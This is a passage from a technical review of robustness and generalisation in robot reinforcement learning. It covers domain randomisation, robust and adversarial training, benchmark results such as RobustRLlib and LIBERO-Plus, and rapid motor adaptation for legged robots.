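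Kadokawa and colleagues trained three policies for each method, so a single lucky training run probably doesn't explain the result. It is less clear which part of the randomisation mattered. In the simulator's fixed settings, the obstacle is a single box with no soil heaped over it, so switching off the main randomisation may have removed much of the variety in the task as well as the uncertainty about the physics. The policies trained this way tended to dig repeatedly in similar places, which the team attributes to the narrow range of situations in their training. The result may be evidence about generalisation as much as about robustness.

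Randomisation also made the task hard to learn. Policies that trained on buried obstacles from the start stayed at about 30% success or below in simulation. The team therefore used a *curriculum*, a sequence of training stages that get harder. Training began with an obstacle on a bare surface, then added a flat layer of soil, and finally buried the obstacle, moving to the next stage when the policy reached a 95% success rate. With the curriculum, the policy passed 90% within three days. The early stages also took less computing time, since a simulated dig took about twenty times as long to compute in the last stage as in the first.

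### How wide should the ranges be?

Kadokawa and colleagues checked one of their ranges, the one for soil mass, against the real machine. They sent the same digging commands to the excavator and the simulator, and the simulated bucket paths across that range spanned the real ones. A range that is too narrow may leave out the real machine, but one that is too wide often makes the policy perform worse on it, because the policy must also handle machines that don't exist.

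Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, report a case where more randomisation went with worse results. Their policies had to swing a pendulum upright by driving the cart it hung from back and forth on a short track. The first policy, trained without randomisation, worked in simulation. On the hardware, it drove the motor voltage almost from one limit to the other in under 50 milliseconds and broke a plastic wheel in about two seconds.

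The team then added a filter that smooths the commands and tried three randomisation schemes. The first varied every physical parameter by up to 10%, the second varied only three motor parameters by up to 5%, and the third varied those three and the friction in the pendulum's hinge by up to 10%. Only the policy from the second scheme worked on the real cart. Policies trained with the filter but no randomisation also failed.

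This does not show that three parameters are better than four, because the width of the ranges and the length of the curriculum also changed. Xu and Tran call their campaign limited. Perhaps the more useful finding is that the failures were hard to predict from simulation. With no noise or moderate noise, the policies trained with a curriculum under each of the three schemes swung the pendulum up in all 100 simulated runs. They differed only under the strongest noise, where the successful policy swung it up in all 100 runs and the other two did so in 88 each.

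The successful scheme was not strictly realistic either, because it sampled the motor's torque and voltage constants separately. In an ideal motor the two are equal in standard units, and the team's nominal model sets both to 0.00767, so some of the simulated motors could not exist. Sampling parameters separately easily creates such impossible combinations, though a 5% range keeps them close to the real motor.

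Domain randomisation can vary only what the simulator contains, so varying thruster strength would not have prepared the catamaran for the rate limit missing from its simulator. It also still optimises average performance, so a policy can score well yet fail completely in rare conditions.

### Planning for the worst case

*Robust Markov decision processes* replace the average with a worst case. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The designers specify a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models, any of which might be the true one, and look for the policy that solves

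$$\max_{\pi}\, \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\, J(\pi; P).$$

The inner part is the worst-case criterion from the previous section, and the outer part picks the policy that scores best on it.

Ordinary planning solves the non-robust problem by assigning each state a value $V(s)$, the return that the best policy can expect from there. It starts with rough values and improves them with the *Bellman update*,

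$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right].$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. The robust version inserts a minimum:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P(\cdot \mid s,a)\, \in\, \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right].$$

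Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of possible transition probabilities for one state and one action. The update finds the least favourable probabilities in the set for each action, then chooses the action that does best under them.

Suppose a robot can take a short cut to a state worth 10, but if it slips, it ends up in a state worth 0. A longer route always leads to a state worth 8. There is no immediate reward and no discounting. If the chance of slipping is 10%, the short cut is worth 9 and the ordinary update chooses it. If the designers know only that the chance is between 5% and 30%, the robust update uses the worst case, 30%, so it values the short cut at 7 and chooses the longer route.

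This calculation treats each state and action separately, which is correct only if the set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every combination of the individual possibilities. Knowing the true probabilities in one state then does not narrow down those in another. This property is called *rectangularity*, because two independent ranges drawn on two axes form a rectangle. When it holds, the worst cases found one at a time combine into a single model in $\mathcal{P}$, and repeating the update leads to the right answer. Without it, the worst choice in one state restricts what is possible in the others, so a program has to search over whole models at once. That problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

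Physical uncertainty is rarely rectangular, because a fault such as a worn wheel is the same in every aisle. Suppose the warehouse robot has a fault that makes it drift either always to the left or always to the right, but nobody knows which. It has to pass through two aisles. In the first, a left drift halves its chance of getting through and a right drift does no harm. In the second, the effects are reversed. Whichever fault the robot has, it gets through both aisles half the time. The rectangular update, however, assumes the worst drift in each aisle separately, left in the first and right in the second, so it values the route at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a detour works 40% of the time, the resulting policy takes it, although the direct route is better under either fault.

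Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by adding environments that cannot occur, and the policy may perform worse in real ones because it guards against them. Domain randomisation avoids this error because it draws each parameter once per run and holds it fixed, so a simulated robot that drifts left does so in both aisles.

A continuous robot task has too many states for the exact update, so practical methods approximate it with neural networks. RFQI, one of the methods in *RobustRLlib*, learns from a fixed log of past transitions. Its set contains every transition model within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the logged data, where $\rho$ is the largest share of probability that can move from one set of outcomes to another. Chen and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 for two tasks and 0.3 for the other four. Moving 30% of the probability to bad outcomes at every step is a severe disturbance,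 but it doesn't obviously correspond to a heavier load or a slippery floor, so it can be hard to tell what an RFQI policy is robust to.

RAMBO, another method in the library, learns a model of the dynamics. It alters the model to lower the policy's expected return, while a second term in the training objective keeps the model close to the recorded data. The policy then trains on short runs simulated by the model, starting from recorded states. This keeps the bad cases nearer to what the data support, but it depends on a good model.

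### Training against an adversary

In the method that Pinto and colleagues introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a second policy learns to push the robot. The first policy earns the usual reward, and the adversary earns the negative of it. If $\nu$ is the adversary's policy and $f_t$ is the force it applies, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad \|f_t\| \le F.$$

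The limit $F$ matters because an adversary with unlimited force could hold the robot down. The two policies train in turns, each while the other is frozen. As the first policy learns to resist one kind of push, the adversary looks for another, so training concentrates on the policy's current weaknesses. With random draws, most of the training is on disturbances that may already be easy for the policy.

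The forces can also stand in for errors in the simulator, because an error such as a wrong friction value affects the machine much as a small unmodelled force would. They are a poor substitute for delays or faulty sensors.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez say the main difficulty is keeping the policy and the adversary in balance. An adversary that is too strong early on leaves the policy with almost no successes to learn from, and one that is too weak teaches it nothing. Chen and colleagues' settings show how much tuning this can take. For the simulated hopper, the adversary applied up to 5 newtons to the foot, and the policy and adversary trained in equal turns. For a simulated racing car, one version of the method gave the driving policy five turns for each of the adversary's, used a warm-up of 300,000 steps, and switched the force off with a probability of one half.

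Alternating training is also not guaranteed to find the worst case. Each side improves only against its current opponent, so the policy may learn to resist one adversary but remain vulnerable to another.

Other adversaries alter what the policy observes rather than the physical world. In ATLA, the adversary is again a learned policy, which adds a bounded error to each observation. For the hopper, the bound is 0.075 after the readings are put on a common scale. A variant, ATLA-SA, adds a penalty during training when a small change to the observation would greatly change the policy's action. It also gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it recognise persistent errors. The penalty suits cases where similar readings call for similar actions, but it may hinder the policy where a small difference matters, such as whether a robot's foot is just above the ground or just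 touching it.

### Limits on cost

All of these methods protect the reward, but the reward may say nothing about safety. *Robust safe* methods therefore add a separate cost, such as a charge for pushing a joint past its limit, and a budget $d$ for the total. The aim is then

$$\max_{\pi}\, \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d,$$

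where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\sup$ means the highest value over the set. The policy has to stay within budget even in the model that makes its costs highest.

One such method, SPiDR, trains under domain randomisation and compares the next states that several randomised simulators predict for the same action. It increases the cost in proportion to how much the predictions differ, so the policy learns to avoid situations whose consequences depend on physics the designers are unsure about. Another method, RAMU, generates several slightly altered next states and gives the bad ones extra weight when it estimates both reward and cost.

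Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish limits on the expected cost from limits on the probability of a high cost. With a budget of 20, a robot that incurs a cost of 10 in nine runs and 110 in the tenth meets the budget on average, even though the cost of the tenth run was more than five times the budget.

### What the methods add to ordinary training

Most authors test their own method on their own choice of disturbances, which makes published results hard to compare. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues ran 23 algorithms (six standard, 15 robust and two robust safe) through a common set of tests. They used 273 perturbation configurations, of which 220 varied one factor at a time, 44 compared types of disturbance on the hopper, and nine were for the test of combined disturbances. For all 273, they trained each method five times, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per configuration.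 They tested three of the robust methods on advanced robot tasks, described below. All the tests ran in simulation.

The broad grid compared 14 robust methods with the six standard ones on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, at four levels of disturbance. For the hopper, for example, gravity changed by 10% at the first level and by 40% at the fourth. Scores were normalised so that 100 is usually the return of an expert or a well-trained policy. The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the first level and by 5.1 points at the fourth, where both groups scored lower.

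The lead may have shrunk partly because the tests moved outside the training ranges. On the three walking tasks, the domain randomisation method trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength within 10% of their nominal values, so the first test level was at the edge of its training range and the other three were beyond it.

Robust training also contributes less than the robust methods' lead over standard methods suggests, because each robust method extends an ordinary algorithm, and some of these algorithms are stronger than others. The table's first column of numbers isolates the effect of robust training by comparing robust methods with their own base algorithms, with a 95% interval in brackets. The second compares each family with the average of all six standard methods.

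| Family of methods | Gain over own base | Gain over standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, disturbed simulator | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, generated futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |

*Online* methods train in the simulator, while *offline* methods learn from a fixed dataset. Offline methods that generate possible futures have the largest lead over the standard average, but most of that lead comes from a strong base algorithm. Their gain over that algorithm is small enough that it could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets contain too few of the tested disturbances for offline methods to learn from. Each figure in the first column is based on only one to three methods.

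Even the online gains may be somewhat overstated, because some of the gain might come from longer training. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while the ordinary algorithm they extend trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA results used the same training lengths.

### Do methods protect against what they target?

The library records which kind of disturbance each method is claimed to handle, and the 44 hopper configurations were used to test these claims. Chen and colleagues conclude that the claimed target does not reliably predict where a method does best. Among online methods, though, domain randomisation did best under the changes in dynamics it targets, and also when commands arrived late. ATLA-SA did best under the faulty observations it targets, and also under disturbed actions. Among offline methods, the best one varied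 with the type of disturbance.

An engineer might therefore use the label to decide what to try first, but would still have to test the policy against every disturbance that matters on the machine. These rankings come from one simulated hopper and may change with another task.

### Several disturbances at once

Real machines rarely have only one fault at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore applied combined disturbances to ATLA-SA and RORL, which they describe as their strongest online and offline methods. On both tasks in this test, each method scored less than half of what it scored without disturbances.

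For the hopper, the team used disturbances taken from the training of a real humanoid. They varied friction, mass and motor strength, added noise to the motor commands, pushed the body at intervals and delayed each command by 8 to 16 milliseconds. The changes in dynamics did the most harm on their own. Delay alone lowered the score by about two thirds, because a hopping robot falls over if it corrects its balance too late.

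The other task was a simulated arm that pushes an object, with disturbances based on those of Peng and colleagues but over much wider ranges. The masses of the arm's segments run from 0.03 to 32 times nominal, where Peng and colleagues used 0.25 to 4, and joint damping goes up to 1,800 times nominal instead of 20. The benchmark also moves the goal by 25 cm, which alone lowered the score by about a quarter. A real arm would not plausibly be 32 times heavier than its model, so a low score here is weak evidence about deployment. The hopper result is more worrying because its ranges are moderate.

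Neither test included domain randomisation, the method that had done best against changed dynamics. Changed dynamics did the most damage in both tasks, but ATLA-SA and RORL both target faulty observations. The results show that robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to a mixture, but they don't show how a policy trained on a similar mixture would have done.

### High scores with broken limits

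Chen and colleagues tested the robust safe methods on a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, including different friction, a heavier cabinet and longer delays. SPiDR opened the drawer 99.6% of the time, and domain randomisation matched that rate. But SPiDR kept joint-limit violations within the budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did.

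The comparison shows that a policy can get a nearly perfect task score while breaking the budget in every episode, and that a limit has to be part of the training if the policy is to respect it. It doesn't show that randomisation makes a policy unsafe, because the objective used for domain randomisation didn't include the budget. Even SPiDR broke the budget in about one episode in six.

The same methods also controlled a simulated G1, a two-legged humanoid. The paper reports that the two highest-scoring policies survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed commands, but also that SPiDR had both the best return and the best survival under delay. These claims are hard to reconcile, so the drawer results are clearer evidence.

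### Gravity against blur

Large pretrained models seem to have different weak points. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on demonstrations of two robot arms putting a battery into a computer mouse, then disturbed it in eight ways. They used no robust training, so the test shows where such a model is fragile but not whether any method would help.

At the strongest level of each disturbance, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% with blurred images. Larger changes to the image did not always do more harm. The blur altered the image by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Unlike brightening, blur removes the edges that show where the battery and the slot are.

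The gravity result needs some caution because the team measured how closely the arms' joint movements matched a recorded demonstration, rather than how often the battery ended up in the mouse. An arm whose motors hold it firmly on course would score well under altered gravity even if it dropped the battery.

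## What makes a policy generalise, and how is it measured?

To measure how well a policy generalises, researchers treat all the environments of interest as one family. They label each environment by its *context*, meaning the features that stay fixed during a run, such as floor friction, aisle width or lighting.

### Families of environments

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a family as a *contextual* Markov decision process. Each context $c$ specifies one environment $\mathcal{M}_c$. The context can affect the transitions, reward, observations and starting state, but not the available actions. The policy may or may not observe the context. For example, a warehouse robot's camera shows how wide an aisle is, but the floor's friction may become apparent only when a wheel slips.

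The researchers choose a set of training contexts, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{train}}$, and a set of test contexts, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{test}}$. In a zero-shot test, the policy gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand, although it may still adjust its behaviour within a run. The *generalisation gap* is the mean training return minus the mean test return:

$$G_{\text{gen}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{train}}}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}_c}(\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{test}}}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}_c}(\pi)\right].$$

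If all the training contexts are simulated and the only test context is the real machine, this is the signed version of the performance gap from the first section.

The number of contexts matters separately from the number of runs. A policy that has completed a million training runs in five warehouses has still been trained on only five layouts. According to Kirk and colleagues, more runs in the same contexts help only up to a point, while even a few extra contexts can improve generalisation.

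### A small gap can hide a poor policy

A small generalisation gap, like a small performance gap, does not prove that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a generalisation gap of zero.

The gap can also be small because the test warehouses happen to be easier, and it is hard to interpret if the rewards are on different scales. For example, a robot rewarded for each bin will earn less per hour in a larger building, even if it drives just as well.

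Kirk and colleagues recommend judging policies mainly by their test performance and using the gap between training and test performance as a supplement, for instance to choose between methods with similar test scores. They also suggest that a method with a smaller gap and a slightly lower test score may sometimes be preferable, because its performance after deployment may be closer to its performance in training. This holds only if the gap on the benchmark resembles the gap on the real job, which the benchmark cannot establish.

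### How far the test is from the training

The easiest test uses new conditions drawn from the same range as the training conditions. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a box to a target. From the same ranges of mass and friction, they sampled 400 combinations for training, 50 for choosing the best version of each policy and 50 for the final simulated test. A good score on the last 50 shows that the policy has not merely memorised the first 400, but it does not measure how the policy handles a box heavier than 1 kg, the top of the mass range.

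*Interpolation* tests a value between those used in training. If the training floors have friction of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, a floor at 0.5 is a test of interpolation. A floor at 0.9 is a test of *extrapolation*, because its friction is higher than any used in training.

A test can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, some training runs vary friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others vary gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. Setting both to 0.5 then tests the policy on two values it has experienced separately but never together. This is harder than it may look, because the policy had no chance to learn how low friction and low gravity interact. Including some training runs in which both vary would make the test easier.

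Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to depend also on the type of factor. Friction values have a natural order, so a policy tested at 0.5 may have been trained on values just above and below it. Object types have no such order, and training on boxes and bottles does little to prepare a policy for a sack. Extrapolating to a new category is probably hardest, and changing several factors at once makes any of these tests harder.

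### What has to stay the same

No policy can generalise to every possible change. Suppose that in every training warehouse, the robot has to turn left at an orange pillar. In half of the new warehouses the same rule holds, but in the other half the robot has to turn right, and nothing on site shows which rule applies. A policy that always turns the same way at orange pillars will fail in half of the new warehouses. More training in the original warehouses would not help, because what happens there is compatible with either rule in the new ones.

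Any claim about generalisation relies on an assumption about what the training and test contexts have in common. Common assumptions are that both sets of contexts are random samples from the same distribution, or that certain features, such as the colour of the walls, make no difference to the task. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) classifies generalisation methods by the part of the decision process they change, which helps to identify the assumption each method relies on.

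A wrong assumption can make a policy worse. If the team randomises all the colours in the simulator, the policy learns to ignore colour. This helps if the next warehouse differs only in its paint, but hurts if orange marks the turn. Kirk and colleagues note more generally that a method that improves generalisation in some settings may reduce it in others.

### Unseen contexts hide part of the task

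*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that limited training creates another problem, even when the sensors report everything relevant. Its example is a robot that has to feed the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot has a hand-drawn map that clearly identifies the otter enclosure, so formally nothing is hidden. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, and the best strategy is to go straight to the enclosure.

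A robot that has learned to find the otters by reading a zoo's map may misread the map of a new zoo. Looking through the windows of each enclosure finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, so it is better if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. But ordinary training never favours looking through windows, because reading the map worked better in every training zoo.

The formal version of the argument starts from the environments that remain possible after training. Let $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the probability of each one, given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The expected test return is then

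$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right].$$

The policy has to act in one of these environments without knowing which. This is a partially observable decision process like the one in the first section, except that the hidden part of the state is which environment the policy is in. Ghosh and colleagues call it an *epistemic* POMDP because the partial observability comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from poor sensors. The formula gives the true expected return only if the probabilities assigned before training were right, which is hard to achieve in practice.

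Suppose a robot has to leave a lobby by door A or door B, exactly one of which is unlocked, and a sign indicates which. It has learned to read every sign in the training buildings, so its first try always works there. In a new building with an unfamiliar style of sign, the robot is 70% confident that door A is unlocked. This confidence is accurate, because A is unlocked in 70% of such buildings.

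A policy without memory that always picks the likelier door tries A. In the 30% of buildings where A is locked, the sign looks the same after the failed attempt, so the policy keeps trying A and never gets through. A policy that switches doors after a failure gets through in at most two tries, and in 1.3 on average. The two policies score the same in the training buildings, so training does not favour the one that switches.

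Some randomness also helps a policy that has no memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best such policy for this kind of guessing game chooses each option with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here, the robot would choose A about 60% of the time and need 1.9 tries on average. This is slower than switching, but the robot doesn't get stuck.

The same pattern appeared in an experiment with pictures of clothing. The program had to name the item and lost a point for every wrong guess until it got the right one. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, produced a policy that repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. Two variants matched it in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the remaining labels from most to least likely.

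Switching is useful only if the robot can detect a failure and try again, which it can't do after dropping a glass. The otter example is perhaps more relevant in such cases, because in it a cautious first action is preferable, even though that action is never the best choice in a familiar place.

### What game levels showed

Much of the early evidence on generalisation came from video games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates each level from a random number. This gave researchers an almost endless supply of unseen levels.

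Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, policies trained on the smaller sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In some games the gap was small only because the policy played badly on both training and new levels. The standard test they proposed uses 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version.

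In another experiment, the policy always played the same levels in the same order and moved on only when it completed one. This resembles older Atari benchmarks, which trained and tested policies on nearly identical situations. In most of the games, the policies became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

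Ghosh and colleagues later tested a method based on their argument on four of these games, chosen for their large gaps. The method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalises disagreement between them, and keeps as an option any action that at least one of them favours. It scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. When the maze game had only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy.

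In such benchmarks, a new random seed changes everything at once, so it is hard to tell whether a policy failed because of the layout, the colours or the speed of an opponent. Kirk and colleagues recommended combining random generation with factors that researchers can set one at a time. They also found that test environments varied appearance more often than dynamics. Of the 55 they surveyed, 29 could vary what the policy observes and 19 could vary the dynamics, but only one varied the dynamics alone.

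### Robot models in altered scenes

Later tests of vision-language-action models do vary named factors. By 2025, several of these models had nearly perfect scores on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup". In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten models on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. They moved the main camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, or changed the lighting or the background. In the layout test, they added unfamiliar objects or moved the target object. In another test, they degraded the images, for example with blur, which also did serious harm to π0.5 in the battery task.

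The table shows the percentage of successful runs for five of the models. "Third-person only" is a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the camera on the robot's wrist.

| Model | Original | Camera | Arm pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, third-person only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
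| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

On average across the ten models, moving the camera lowered success by 62 points and changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by 60. The drop was 40 points for degraded images, about 30 each for changes to the lighting and the layout, 25 for reworded instructions and 23 for new backgrounds.

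The original scores did not predict these results well. UniVLA and the third-person version of OpenVLA-OFT both score about 95% on the original tasks, but UniVLA does half as well as OpenVLA-OFT under image noise and in altered layouts. π0 scores nearly nine points higher than π0-FAST on the original tasks, but π0-FAST succeeds about four times as often when the camera has moved. π0-FAST is therefore probably the better choice of the two where the camera is likely to move.

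Fei and colleagues' description of the changes as modest is questionable for the camera, which the tests moved up to twice as far away and as much as 75 degrees around the scene. The changes in the arm's starting pose were smaller, at most about 29 degrees per joint if the published range is in radians, but π0 still failed in 93% of runs.

The models learned the tasks from fixed viewpoints, so the camera test measures extrapolation from a very narrow range. The wrist camera seems to help a great deal, but the test moved only the third-person camera, so models with a wrist camera still had one familiar view. When the researchers blacked out the third-person view, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. That is good evidence for fitting a second camera, but it doesn't show that these models can work from any camera angle.

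### Memorised positions and unused instructions

The layout test combined two changes, adding extra objects to the table and putting the target object in a new place. For five of the models, the extra objects made little difference. Success fell much further when the target object was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had largely learned where the object would be rather than how to find it.

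Rewording the language instruction did relatively little harm, but this may not mean that the models understood it well. When the team deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the group of LIBERO tasks that focuses on different objects. Its success fell substantially only on the long tasks with several stages.

They then changed the task in the instruction. In a scene where the model had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, they asked for the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the soup. The models had little need to use the instructions in training, because the scene alone often identified the task. A policy could therefore score highly on the original benchmark without being able to follow instructions.

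This also makes robustness scores harder to interpret. A policy that ignores an input will be perfectly stable when that input changes. Testers need to include changes that should alter the policy's behaviour as well as changes that should not.

The team also applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each pair, and compared the results with what they would expect if the effects were independent. In the table above, the moved camera leaves OpenVLA-OFT with 61% of its original success and image noise leaves it with 79%. Independent effects would together leave 49%, a success rate of about 47%. The model consistently did worse on the pairs than it would have if the effects were independent. Fei and colleagues call this shortfall a failure of compositional generalisation, but in the terms used by Kirk and colleagues it is closer to extrapolation in two factors at once, because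 the model had not trained on either change separately.

### What higher scores mean

Fei and colleagues turned these changes into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. They also generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its overall success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose.

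The gain, which the paper presents as robustness to unseen variations, was measured on test scenes generated by the same automated process as the training scenes. The retrained model was therefore tested on something closer to new draws from a familiar range, while the original model had to extrapolate. The gain is useful to anyone who can list the likely changes in advance, but it is weaker evidence that the model would handle a change nobody had listed.

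Scores have risen since. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on the original tasks for a *world action model*, which predicts both how the scene will change and what the arm should do. The model succeeded in 96.2% of runs with altered starting poses, where further training had barely helped in 2025. Its developers say that changes of viewpoint and large changes of layout remain unsolved. These are their own figures, and they fine-tuned the model on the "official demonstrations". The 87.8% is weaker evidence of generalisation if those demonstrations already included the benchmark's variations.

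Small differences between published scores may mean little. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks with one attempt at each, and its comparison table for the original LIBERO tasks combines results from papers with different test procedures. Its comparison of its own method with a baseline on the same tasks is more reliable. With one underlying network, the method succeeded on 71 tasks with a moved camera that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline completed. With another network, the figures were 31 and 28. A method that makes one model more robust to a new viewpoint may therefore do little for another.

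### Larger families and real robots

One response is to build much larger families of contexts. *RoboCasa365* (2026) provides 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, with over 600 hours of human demonstrations and 1,600 hours of generated ones. That is enough kitchens for researchers to hold some back for testing and still train on a wide variety. But because all the kitchens are simulated, a policy that does well in the held-out ones may still fail in a real kitchen because of the reality gap.

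*PolaRiS* (2025) turns short videos of real places into simulations. It tested the same policies in the real places and the simulations, and found that scores in its simulations matched real performance much more closely than scores from existing simulated benchmarks did. It calls the existing benchmarks an unreliable signal for improving policies.

Tests on real robots avoid this problem, because the sensor noise, friction and delays are real. But *X2Real* (2026) notes that the number of available robots and rooms limits the scale of these tests, and that the tests are hard to repeat because hardware and procedures differ between laboratories.

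Iannotta and colleagues tested box-pushing policies on three table surfaces with four boxes weighing between 283 and 824 grams, giving each policy five attempts at each combination. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in 93% of simulated tests and 69% of real ones. When the boxes' centre of mass also varied, the success rates were 68% in simulation and 32% in reality. The simulated tests already used new combinations of mass and friction, so most of the drop from simulation to reality probably comes from errors in the simulator rather than from the new contexts, unless the real surfaces were outside the trained range of friction.

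Twelve combinations are manageable, but real workplaces vary in more ways. Six factors with four settings each would make 4,096 combinations, too many to test by hand. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the results so far to choose the next test, concentrating on the configurations expected to be most informative about the policy's overall performance. The paper checks this method with over 700 real trials on each of three tasks and reports better estimates than those from choosing tests at random.

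The factors listed include camera viewpoint, wording, starting positions and table height, making this one of the more thorough tests of real robots in unfamiliar conditions. Moving the robot to an unfamiliar building would be a different test from changing a table's height, because the drawers, lighting and people would all be new at once, and some of the differences would be ones nobody had thought to include as factors.

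## How can a policy cope with conditions it was not trained on?

Domain randomisation trains a policy to behave one way across a range of conditions, so an unloaded robot may walk as cautiously as a fully loaded one. A policy can often do better if it has information about its current conditions. This information can come from several sources and at different times.

| Route | Information needed | When |
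|---|---|---|
| Adaptation from recent history | True physical parameters in the simulator, then ordinary sensor readings | During training, then throughout operation |
| Simulator correction | Recorded motion of the real machine | Before the final round of training |
| Further training on the machine | Many real attempts, each with a reward | After the machine meets the new conditions |
| Broad pretraining | Images or demonstrations from many other places and robots | Before anyone knows where the robot will work |

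### Half a second of walking

How far a joint moves in response to a command depends on the load, the floor and the strength of the motor. Recent commands and sensor readings therefore contain clues about these conditions. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used these clues to control the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, without a camera. Its method, *rapid motor adaptation*, is a form of teacher-student training, in which a teacher uses information available only in simulation and a student learns to manage without it.

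The hidden information here is a list of 17 numbers, $e_t$. It gives the mass and position of the payload, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground under the feet. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses the list into a code of eight numbers, $z_t$. The base policy $\pi$ receives this code along with the robot's state $x_t$ and its previous action:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

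Reinforcement learning trains the two networks together, so the encoder learns to keep the information that helps the policy choose its actions. This stage took 1.2 billion simulated steps and about a day on a desktop computer.

In the second stage, a new network $\phi$, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{minimising } \|\hat{z}_t - z_t\|^2.$$

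The simulator can supply the correct code for every moment, so training the module is ordinary supervised learning. During training, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. This is deliberate, because a robot using the correct code would almost always walk well, and the module would never learn to recognise a stumble.

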